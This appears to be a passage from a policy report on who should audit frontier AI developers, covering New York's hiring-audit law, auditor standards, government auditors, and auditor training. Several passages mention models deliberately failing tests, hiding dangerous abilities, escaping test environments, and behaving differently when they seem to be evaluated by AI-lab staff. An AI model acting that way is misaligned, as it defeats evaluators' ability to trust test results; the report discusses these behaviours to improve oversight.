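The audits were often poor. Gerchick and colleagues found that some auditors had filled in applicants' scores with a random number generator, and such scores can't be used to tell how the tool treats real people. In other reports, the selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. And 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, so the true ratios could have been well below the published ones.

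The law left plenty of room for this. It required auditors to be independent, but there was no accreditation or test of competence. Cen and Alur note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that the city's rules left auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick data "that would give stellar results". Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent.

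Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had found one problem among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". An employer could therefore skip the audit with little risk of a fine, and might choose to do so because publishing a bad ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit.

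That may be changing. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Their post appears on the blog of DCI Consulting, which sells these audits. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner. If the commissioner turns to hiring tools, the city will be a second, fairer test of whether a duty that employers can't ignore brings in more auditors.

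### How far New York's experience applies

Demand for frontier audits should be much more reliable than it was for audits in New York. Illinois uses a revenue threshold, so a developer can't easily decide that the law doesn't apply to it. Illinois also places the duty to get an audit on the company that builds the model. New York placed it on employers, who mostly rented their tools, so auditors had to persuade vendors that the law didn't cover to share data.

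The leading AI developers are also fewer and far richer than the employers covered by the New York law. Groves and colleagues mention that management consultancies were selling AI audits under the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates very large online platforms, but weren't doing any under the New York law. They don't explain why, but a yearly calculation for a local employer probably paid too little to interest a big consultancy. The leading AI developers are much more like the European clients, so large firms will probably want to audit them.

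New York's experience is weak evidence about the supply of skills, though. A competent statistician could probably learn to calculate impact ratios in a few days. Working out whether a model is failing a test on purpose is a research problem. Eleven auditors turned up within sixteen months to calculate impact ratios, but that doesn't mean people who can detect deliberate failure would turn up as quickly.

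The poor quality of the New York audits is more directly relevant, since Illinois also requires auditors to be independent without specifying what competence they need. Outsiders caught the mistakes in New York because the tables were public and the sums were easy. Much of a frontier audit would be confidential, so bad work would be harder to spot.

### Phasing in the duty

The main objection to requiring audits now is that auditors will cut corners if the law requires work they can't yet do. Suppose that next year a state required AAL-4, the highest assurance level, which isn't yet feasible. Honest firms would have to turn the work down. Developers would still need a signed report by the deadline, so they would hire the firms that cared least about whether it was true. The auditors hired because of the law would therefore work at those firms. Brundage and colleagues want auditing to grow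 quickly, but they warn that without high standards it could "devolve into a checkbox exercise".

Supporters of a mandate can reply that lawmakers should first require only what auditors can already do, then raise the requirement on a published schedule. This fits the paper's plan, which starts at AAL-1. The table shows how a schedule might work for eight developers, again assuming each auditor spends 40 weeks a year on engagements.

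| Year | Required of each developer | Team and length of each engagement | Full-time auditors needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One compliance audit | 6 people, 8 weeks | 10 |
| 2 | One compliance audit, one risk evaluation | 6 people, 8 weeks | 19 |
| 3 | One compliance audit, three risk evaluations | 6 people, 8 weeks | 38 |
| 4 | One compliance audit, three risk evaluations | 15 people, 8 weeks | 96 |

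Finding ten auditors in the first year is realistic, because the scarce technical evaluators are mostly needed later. The last step is the largest increase, and a cautious legislature might spread it over two years.

Governments could also create steady demand for audits without requiring them of every developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest requiring audits of developers that sell to the government, with stricter requirements for uses such as health and defence. Audit firms could then hire with more confidence.

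A schedule only helps if firms believe the dates. New York postponed the start of its law twice and, partway through, changed the required statistic from an average to a median. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the change had caused delays and extra work. If a firm hires early and the requirement is then delayed, it has to pay its staff to wait, and next time it will probably hire at the last minute. Regulators in other fields have also moved deadlines when they ran short of assessors. It would be safer to make the first requirement so modest that nobody has a good reason to postpone it.

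But phasing wouldn't solve the problem of careless auditors. Many of the New York audits were bad even though they were easy, and Timko and Schmidt report that the comptroller found the city's reviews of them inadequate. Someone competent would have to check a sample of frontier audits, starting in the first year. Redoing two of the eight audits in the table's first year would take two or three more full-time people, who would have to come from the same small pool.

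## The case for setting standards before growing

New York required AI audits before anyone had defined a competent auditor, and many of the audits were poor. People who want standards first expect the same result for frontier AI if laws and pledges expand auditing now. They want a public or professional body to define a competent audit and decide who may perform one before many developers have to buy one. Their argument holds even if auditors are honest, as long as readers can't tell a good audit from a bad one.

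### How careless auditors could drive out careful ones

An auditor may report that a developer's test environment is sealed after attacking it for six weeks or after spending an afternoon with the network diagram, and an insurer who reads the report can't tell which. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2023) argue in *Who Audits the Auditors?* that without widely used standards, claims that someone has audited an AI product are hard to verify and may even make harm worse.

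Suppose a developer would gain $4 million in new contracts and cheaper insurance from a report that readers knew to be careful, but $1 million from one they knew to be shallow. A careful audit costs the auditor $3 million and a shallow one $500,000. Eight of the ten auditors in the market are careful. Readers know roughly this mix but not which auditors are careful, so they treat every report as average, which makes it worth $3.4 million to the developer. A careful auditor can charge that much and make a profit.

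Then demand rises and five new firms enter, all of them shallow. Only eight of the 15 auditors are now careful, and the average report is worth $2.6 million. A careful auditor would lose $400,000 on each job and must either leave the market or start doing shallow work. The shallow firms make a profit of $2.1 million on each job, so more of them enter. In the end a report is worth $1 million, and readers can infer from the word "audited" only that the developer paid someone. The economist George Akerlof used similar reasoning in 1970 to explain why owners of good second-hand cars might not sell them.

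With these invented numbers, careful auditors can stay in business only while they make up at least two-thirds of the field. The argument for setting standards before growth is that a rule excluding the five firms that do shallow audits would have kept the other eight in business. The same rule might come too late if it were adopted after those eight had left.

Unlike people buying used cars, AI developers can see what they are getting. A developer watches the auditor work and may prefer one who doesn't look very hard, so a lenient auditor can win the job without charging less. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to audits of companies' environmental and social records, where vague criteria can turn certificates into "cheap talk" and where companies have compromised auditors by selecting, paying or employing them. A legal duty to be audited could make this worse if any signed report satisfies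 it.

The least certain step in the argument is that careful auditors leave. New York's published audits show that careless auditors entered the market, but not that they drove anyone out. In frontier AI, METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic, so a cheaper firm couldn't have undercut it. The field also has so few auditors that people who follow it know them by name, and a good reputation can help careful ones stay. But reputation will be less useful when there are thirty firms instead of five, especially if developers redact most of the evidence. Studies of pollution inspectors, covered later, test more directly whether lenient auditors outcompete careful ones.

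### What the White House accord leaves open

Companies are already hiring auditors under the White House accord, although it doesn't say who qualifies as one. Desai, Schellman's chief executive, has criticised this gap and gives the example of a firm that assesses safety controls it helped to design. The accord's wording doesn't clearly rule that out. Desai notes that the assurance profession has spent decades developing rules on competence and independence for financial reporting, cybersecurity and privacy.

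Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so rules borrowed from that profession would suit it better than they would suit an unaccredited research nonprofit. But Desai also warns against making audits so expensive that smaller developers can't take part.

OpenAI has shown how a company can interpret the accord for itself. On November 16 it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, and said this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds this plausible but says the agreements fall short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees.

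The loose wording did no obvious harm in this case because OpenAI chose four respected groups, all of which Mowshowitz considers credible. But the wording allowed almost any assessor, and another signatory might choose less carefully.

### Who would approve, inspect, pay and punish auditors

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of public companies. It would be a nonprofit, partly so that it could pay staff more than the government does. It would set standards, subject to final government approval, and accredit auditors. It could inspect an audit by having a second auditor redo it with the same access. For serious violations, it could fine auditors, refer them for enforcement or revoke their accreditation.

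The paper also proposes ways to keep the industry from controlling the body. Many board members would come from outside AI and auditing, the body's funding would come from several sources, and more than one government could appoint and remove board members. The paper doesn't settle who would pay for the audits themselves, though it calls for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. If developers continued to choose and pay their auditors, they could still look for the most lenient accredited one, and the body's inspectors would have to catch any lax audits that resulted.

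The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits. Fees from AI companies would fund it. Developers could no longer choose their auditors, so auditors would have less reason to please them in the hope of being rehired. The clearinghouse could also track the whole pool of auditors and avoid assigning the only available virologist to two developers in the same month.

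Making the fees opt-in weakens the proposal, because a developer that wants a lenient auditor has the least reason to join unless its customers or the law require it. The proposal also responds to a concern that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. A federal clearinghouse could face the same pressure when deciding whom to accredit.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a nonprofit that regulates US brokers and is funded by them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that the new body would develop tests for dangerous abilities and for deception, and update them every quarter. The private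 sector would supply most of the computing power and technical staff. That would ease the shortage of testers, but many of them would presumably come from the companies whose models they were testing.

Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Most board members would be independent. Fortune (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the SEC would oversee the new body, as it does FINRA. By mid-September OpenAI had confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

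The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the three companies intended to go ahead with the plan without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would reportedly set standards for certifying outside auditors as well as for testing models. Developers would thus have created the organisation that decides who is fit to audit them. SEC supervision is FINRA's main safeguard against that kind of conflict, and the new plan has no equivalent.

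The UK has taken a lighter approach, aimed at all kinds of AI assurance. In its 2025 roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology considered three ways to raise quality. The law firm Burges Salmon lists these as registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that firms follow, and accrediting the firms. The department decided to start with individuals because, according to the roadmap as quoted by another law firm, Wiggin (2025), the market was too young to "develop generalisable requirements to certify organisations".

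Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium* (2026) reported the next step in June. According to BCS, the professional institute leading the consortium, its members will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and work out what information assurance providers need. Their initial term is one year. Even if they finish within that year, the UK will have taken 21 months to go from a roadmap to a voluntary code. The government that published the roadmap has since left office. Separately, the national accreditation body, UKAS, is developing accreditation for firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, which cover only management systems.

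| Proposal | Who approves auditors | Who inspects their work | Who pays | What happens to a bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | A nonprofit oversight body | The same body | Several sources fund the body; payment for audits is undecided | Fines, referral for enforcement or loss of accreditation |
| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | The clearinghouse, under government oversight | AI companies that opt in | Presumably loss of accreditation |
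| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | The authority, under standards it sets | Not announced | Presumably AI companies | Not announced |
| UK roadmap and consortium | Nobody yet; individual registration may follow | Nobody yet | The client | Nothing yet; the code is voluntary |

The oversight body has the clearest penalties, but the clearinghouse does more to stop developers from picking lenient auditors. A government could combine them by assigning auditors centrally and having a separate body inspect a sample of their work. But either institution would need technical staff. If the field had 50 qualified auditors and the new body hired ten as inspectors, a fifth of them would stop doing audits.

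### Whether the science can support a standard

All these plans depend on experts agreeing on what a good audit is. Some critics doubt that experts can agree yet, at least on the parts that involve testing models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, has stressed how hard it is to build reliable evaluations. Brundage and colleagues favour standards but acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted audit criteria that are detailed enough.

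Suppose a standard required auditors to certify that a model wasn't hiding dangerous abilities, but no test could reliably tell. Accredited auditors would still have to report something, so they would be guessing, as today's unaccredited evaluators would, but readers would trust them more. Accreditation would then create the false assurance its supporters want it to prevent.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important risks or protect companies more than people. Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote it, says in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026) that outside testing needs measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the relevant outsiders, and a duty on companies to fix what testers find. Setting standards for auditors wouldn't create that duty.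 The Ada Lovelace Institute makes a similar criticism of New York's law, which required employers to show applicants the audit results but not to stop using a biased tool.

Another concern is who would write the standards. Auditors who trained with a developer's staff, share their friends and rely on the same donors may come to see risks as the developer does, without anyone offering them money, which is sometimes called cultural capture. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces such ties among the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum. Rajiv Dattani, for example, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, sits on METR's board, was once its chief operating officer and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, formerly OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, co-founded Guidelight, another organisation Bak-Coleman discusses.

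These ties don't show that anyone softened a finding, and METR has published unwelcome findings about both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a standard written by such a small group could spread the group's blind spots to every auditor. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1, the Forum's standard for independence, can't deal with evaluators who hope a developer will let them do its next evaluation. Assigning evaluators centrally would help with that problem, but a stricter disclosure form probably wouldn't.

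The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because some rules don't depend on the science of evaluation. A standard could already bar auditors from checking controls they designed, and require them to publish what they asked to see and what the developer refused to show them. It could also set minimum requirements for checking incident records and access controls, which security auditors have long experience with. For hidden abilities, it could require auditors to report their evidence and say that they can't reach a conclusion.

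Researchers could also measure whether the field is ready for more. Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports, at least quarterly, on the number of auditors and the quality of their work. One proposed measure is whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. If they usually agreed about network security but not about deception, a standard could set firm requirements for network security and leave those for deception open. Agreement wouldn't prove that the auditors were right, since they could share a mistake, but frequent disagreement would be a good reason to wait. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks companies to let embedded evaluators share where their conclusions differ, which would help researchers measure agreement.

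### Whether early standards would freeze bad methods

Even a standard that suits today's models could soon be out of date. If a standard listed 200 escape attempts that every auditor had to make against a developer's test environment, developers would learn the list and block all 200, but next year's models might find another way out. Auditors who kept to the list would meet the standard but miss the new escape route. Skipping part of the list to try other attacks might reveal it, but the auditor could then fail an inspection.

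Brundage and colleagues warn that companies optimise for whatever a standard measures, and that traditional standards take years to update while AI changes within months. They propose standards with "durable goals but evolving practices". For example, a standard might tell the auditor to find out whether a model can reach the open internet without anyone noticing. The auditor would choose the attacks and document them well enough for another auditor to repeat the work.

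Other proposals make a similar split between goals and methods. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, an advocacy group for independent verification organisations, proposes that government set the safety outcomes and license private organisations to check whether AI systems meet them. Hassabis's quarterly updates would keep the tests current. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes a pooled fund for assessments, with a set of approved methods that could change as the technology does.

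This answers the objection well, but it makes the shortage of auditors worse. A junior inspector can check whether an auditor ran 200 listed attacks, but judging whether the auditor chose sensible attacks takes someone who could have done the audit. Open-ended goals also give a lenient auditor more room to claim that a light check was enough, and Brundage and colleagues warn that overly flexible standards encourage developers to shop for a favourable opinion. A small team of expert inspectors could probably cover the eight or so current developers, but hundreds of audits a year would be much harder.

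Early standards could also protect firms already in the market. The Tech Policy Press proposal would require assessors to have a track record in red-teaming, which a new firm can't get until someone hires it. ISMS.online, which sells compliance software, notes that standardised processes could shut out smaller firms with fewer resources. If only five firms qualified at first, a strict rule might preserve quality but leave most developers without an auditor.

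Brundage and colleagues propose letting people without accreditation take limited roles in audits, such as technical analysis, while an accredited auditor takes responsibility for the result. They also suggest training graduate students, postdocs and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income. A standard that counted supervised work towards accreditation would help newcomers enter the field, provided the few accredited auditors had time to supervise them.

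## The case for government auditors

Any body that oversees auditors needs inspectors who could do the audits themselves. If a government has to hire such people anyway, it could also have them do the most sensitive audits, permanently or until private firms are ready. Public employees don't depend on a developer to hire them again, and they can hold the clearances needed to compare a model's answers with classified weapons data. A law can also require developers to show them what they ask for, whereas METR saw only what Anthropic agreed to show it.

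Some White House officials and AI executives also think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading developers, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). METR takes no money from those companies, but one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. Government employment can remove auditors' financial dependence on developers, but government auditors would still have ties to them because governments recruit from the same small field. In mid-2026, the chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute was a former head of OpenAI's governance team.

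### When public bodies do the auditing

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine fields in which someone has to check risky products or companies: aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The platform rules are European and the rest are American.

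They divided each audit into three steps (developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it) and recorded who does each one. They then rated each field low (1), medium (2) or high (3) on up to seven conditions, using rough stand-ins where they had no direct measure. They used the UK's National Risk Register for harm to outsiders and salaries for how specialised the skills are. They measured market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For AI, they assumed six developers, two with 25% of the market and four with 12.5%, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5² = 1,875. They counted anything above 1,000 as high.

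Nuclear cybersecurity had the highest average, 2.66, followed by aviation at 2.43 and medical devices at 2.29. Public bodies take part in all three steps in each of these fields. Company accounts and radio devices, where private parties do most of the work, averaged 1.43. Public bodies tend to be more involved when the possible harm to outsiders is severe, the risks are uncertain, checking is expensive and the information is sensitive. They also do more when there are only a few companies to audit, since no agency could test every new radio device itself.

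The scores for AI range from 1.7, similar to credit ratings, to 2.86, higher than nuclear plants. Policymakers therefore can't use the comparison to decide who should audit AI until they decide how dangerous it is. If they think the danger is severe, Stein and colleagues would have public staff or publicly appointed experts run the tests that bear on national security and need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms, under public oversight, could review governance and security and run tests that need only the model's inputs and outputs.

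That division would put government staff in technical evaluation, where the shortage is probably worst. But the study describes how governments divide the work, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't measure whether the division keeps anyone safe. Aviation ranks second for public involvement, yet its regulator missed a fatal flaw in the Boeing 737 MAX.

### How many staff a public body would need

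Stein and colleagues estimated in 2024 that a public body in the US or EU could need hundreds of auditing staff. One of their methods extrapolates from staffing at other regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about 1,822 people doing audit-like work for an industry with $63 billion in revenue, or about 29 people per billion dollars. At that ratio, the US generative AI industry, which they sized at $25 billion, would need about 720. The same calculation based on medical device regulation gives about 160.

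Their nuclear figure, 1,250 to 2,000, is much less convincing. They divided 36 staff by the revenue of the small nuclear cybersecurity market, about $0.36 billion, instead of the revenue of the whole nuclear industry. That division also gives 100 staff per billion dollars, not the 67 in their appendix.

Revenue is a poor guide to the need for auditors, as they concede. The industry has grown a great deal since 2024. If its US revenue were now $100 billion, the aviation and medical ratios would imply a need for 650 to 2,900 people, even if the number of developers to audit had not grown.

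Their other method holds up better. In early 2024, they asked eleven people who work on AI audits at developers, regulators, universities and nonprofits what it would take to audit one new model. The answers for "1-3 years" ahead apply to roughly the present.

| Work on one model | People needed for a month |
|---|---|
| Expert red-teaming | 10–100 |
| Drawing out dangerous abilities and tendencies | 10–100 |
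| Studying how people use the model | 10–100 |
| Studying its wider effects on society | 10–100 |
| Judging the results | 3–20 |
| Managing the project | 2–5 |
| Total | 45–425 |

Suppose eight developers each release one major model a year, and each auditor can spend 40 weeks a year on audits. The totals in the table would then require 39 to 370 full-time auditors, or about 120 to 1,100 if each developer made three major releases a year. The upper figures apply only if every kind of test needs its largest team, which is unlikely. The lower figures are close to the earlier estimate of 40 to 150.

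A government that ran only the first two kinds of test would need between 17 and 174 people to test eight models a year. So "hundreds" is still a reasonable estimate for an agency that runs every kind of test, but one that ran only the most sensitive tests could start with a few dozen.

### What governments have now

Britain has come closest to building such a body. It launched what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and by mid-2026 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Spread over four years, that would raise the annual budget by about 45%.

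The institute has managed this partly by paying more than the civil service normally does. The AI Security Institute's *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, a job advertisement from August 2026, lists salaries between £65,000 and £145,000 for most recruits. At the top level, the salary is a base of £74,605 plus a "technical allowance" of £70,395. The leading developers still pay senior researchers several times as much, and the institute has lost some of its best-known people. Its careers page now lists Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director.

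The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, but the standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level requires ten. A foreign researcher could start testing models quickly but might wait years for access to the most secret material, and that access is one of the main reasons to use government auditors.

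Most of the institute's technical staff do research, and it doesn't carry out company-wide audits. But Britain hired about as many specialists in three years as the audits of eight developers might need, which is good evidence that a government can hire on that scale if it wants to.

The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but they included lawyers, economists and policy specialists, and the office has many other duties. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, which lets it use outside skills without letting the developer choose the evaluator.

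The United States is in a much weaker position. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for the body that became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026, three months after his selection (PYMNTS, *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). The administration has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. An Associated Press story from November, published by ABC as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), calls the centre "tiny" and reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

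Congress may give the centre more resources. In June the House science committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise funding, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a federal bill that would give the centre $100 million a year to evaluate models itself and to manage a system of IVOs. Half of that would pay for 100 staff at $500,000 each, including overheads.

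Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed on the December deadlines. For now, though, the administration has left it to the developers to hire the auditors.

### The Jacobs and Beyer plan

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer are working on a bill that, Jacobs told Irwin, would have the government do some of the auditing itself until there are enough working IVOs to take over. Jacobs and Beyer haven't released the text, so it isn't clear which audits the government would do, for how long, or with whose staff.

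In 2025, a California State Assembly committee tried another way of dealing with the shortage. Its draft of SB 53 required annual audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law left the audits out. Under the draft, developers would have gone more than four years without a required audit, whereas under the Jacobs and Beyer plan someone would check them throughout.

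Such a handover has some precedent. Stein and colleagues found that in aviation, medical devices and some areas of cybersecurity, public bodies learned from their access to companies, wrote more standardised guidelines, and gradually left more auditing to private firms. The government could do the same for AI by working out how to test for a dangerous ability and then publishing as much of the method as it safely can.

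Government auditing intended as a temporary measure could become permanent. A private firm won't spend millions on an audit team if the government is already doing the work and might continue. The government would also be hiring from the pool of auditors that private firms need. A bill could reduce both problems by setting a date for handing each type of audit over to private firms and by requiring government teams to include trainees from those firms. Compliance audits could be handed over first, while tests that involve classified information might always stay with the government.

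### Pay, politics and slow hiring

Irwin reports that most people who work on IVOs in the United States assume that government is too bureaucratic to keep up with AI and that politics would interfere with staffing and funding. She notes that critics make the same complaint about the Food and Drug Administration's slow approval of drugs.

Pay is the easiest of these problems to fix. Ordinary federal salaries are capped just below $200,000, but Congress can exempt an agency from the pay scale. The British allowance shows how a government can raise specialists' pay without raising everyone else's. Even then, the government would have to rely on people who accept less than a developer would pay because they want to do public work.

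Slow hiring is a harder problem. In September 2026, the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). An AI agency that recruited 50 evaluators in January might not be able to use them on sensitive work until much later in the year, and some would have taken other jobs by then.

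Secondments can help. Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts agreed in advance, and call on them when work surges. If the government cleared those experts before it needed them, they could start within days. But someone on loan from a developer shouldn't audit that developer or its closest rivals, which could rule out much of the work because there are so few developers.

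States have smaller budgets, and so far they have been the only governments to require audits. A levy on developers could fund state auditors. If eight developers each paid $10 million a year, the $80 million would support 160 auditors at $500,000 each. For any developer that meets the Illinois threshold of $500 million in revenue, the levy would be at most 2% of revenue. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

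More money can't do much to protect government auditors from political pressure. The US centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its staff have recently had to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An administration that wanted a model released, or was in a dispute with its developer, could pressure the people testing it. *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), a commentary on Federal News Network, argues for rebuilding the government's expertise now. That would be valuable even if private firms did most of the audits, but relying on the government as the only auditor would be risky when it has left this one small centre without a permanent leader.

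### How the FAA came to rely on Boeing

An understaffed public auditor may end up asking the company to check itself. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees approve parts of an aircraft design on its behalf. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all this work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. There were around 1,500 of them, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 people.

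The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on data from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

An international panel of aviation authorities reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't fully understood MCAS, partly because Boeing had made it more powerful during development and information about it reached the agency in fragments. The panel also found too few experienced staff in the FAA's Boeing office and signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf. In 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that engineers in that office struggled to both certify aircraft and oversee Boeing.

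The House transportation committee's 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test. They had the skill and access that an outside auditor would want, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the regulator.

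Congress kept delegation, under which flying had been very safe for decades. A law passed in December 2020 gave the FAA more control over which manufacturers' employees could act for it and gave those employees more protection against interference. An AI agency with 20 evaluators would make the equivalent mistake if it let a developer's own safety team run the dangerous-capability tests and then reviewed the write-up. Hiring an outside firm would be different, provided the agency chose the firm and the firm reported to the agency.

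The 1,822 people in Stein and colleagues' staffing estimate all work for the FAA. The estimate leaves out the employees of Boeing and other manufacturers who did much of the checking, so an AI agency that wanted to avoid that kind of delegation would need more people than the aviation ratio suggests.

### Examiners who work inside banks

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom US regulators station inside the largest banks. One of those regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), charges the banks for its costs and can pay its staff more than most federal agencies can, which addresses two of the objections above.

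Examiners from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) can demand a bank's records, and the OCC can order the bank to change its practices. METR's team at Anthropic has no such legal powers and is there only because Anthropic invited it.

Even with those powers, on-site examiners can miss serious problems if they don't ask about the right things in time. The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, and they had the right to see almost everything. That year, traders in the bank's London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate subcommittee found in 2013 that the bank had left important data out of its routine reports, and that the OCC hadn't noticed the omission or followed up when the traders repeatedly broke their risk limits.

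Stationing 65 people at each of eight AI developers would take 520 people, far more than the field could supply. JPMorgan is much larger than any of these developers, so a smaller team might be enough at each one. A legislature could also give a team of six the examiners' powers without waiting for the field to grow.

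## How long it takes to train an auditor

Governments, nonprofits and audit firms would all be hiring from the same small field, so the shortage will last until someone trains more people. No one has followed a group of beginners until they could lead a frontier AI audit. The nearest evidence, from programmes that train AI safety researchers, suggests that a capable technical graduate would need one to two years. A security tester or a former AI company engineer could do part of the job much sooner. But the need for experienced people to supervise newcomers probably limits growth more than the length of any course.

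### The skills an audit needs

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance. The work requires at least seven skills, which people usually learn in different jobs.

| Skill | What the auditor can do with it | Who often has it already |
|---|---|---|
| Running model tests | Give a model the right tools and find out what it can really do | Machine-learning researchers |
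| Knowing how tests mislead | Notice that a model is holding back, or that a good score means little | A few evaluation researchers |
| Information security | Check whether a thief could take a model, or a model could get out | Security testers |
| Knowledge of hazards | Judge whether a model's advice on a virus would work | Biologists, chemists, weapons experts |
| Audit method | Choose a sample, trace evidence to its source and document a conclusion | Accountants, certification auditors |
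| Interviewing | Find out what staff do when nobody is checking | Auditors, investigators |
| Governance | Tell whether a safety committee could really stop a launch | Lawyers, compliance staff |

Hardly anyone has all seven, but a team can divide them among its members. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with specialty endorsements, which might let a virologist qualify to judge biological risks without learning to inspect a neural network. Specialists are quicker to train than generalists, but the team's leader still has to know enough about each specialty to notice when a colleague's evidence doesn't support the conclusion.

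Knowing how tests mislead is probably the hardest skill to teach, because the experts are still working it out. In an experiment Transluce reported in August 2026, models given the same tasks tended to answer more cautiously and reason at greater length when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so auditors have less evidence of when this happens. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

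Experts also disagree about what to do instead. Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who wants audit teams to match the developer's, thinks auditors should sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being tested. Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems. A trainee can learn about this disagreement in an afternoon, but learning to judge a particular result probably requires working with someone who has been fooled by such results.

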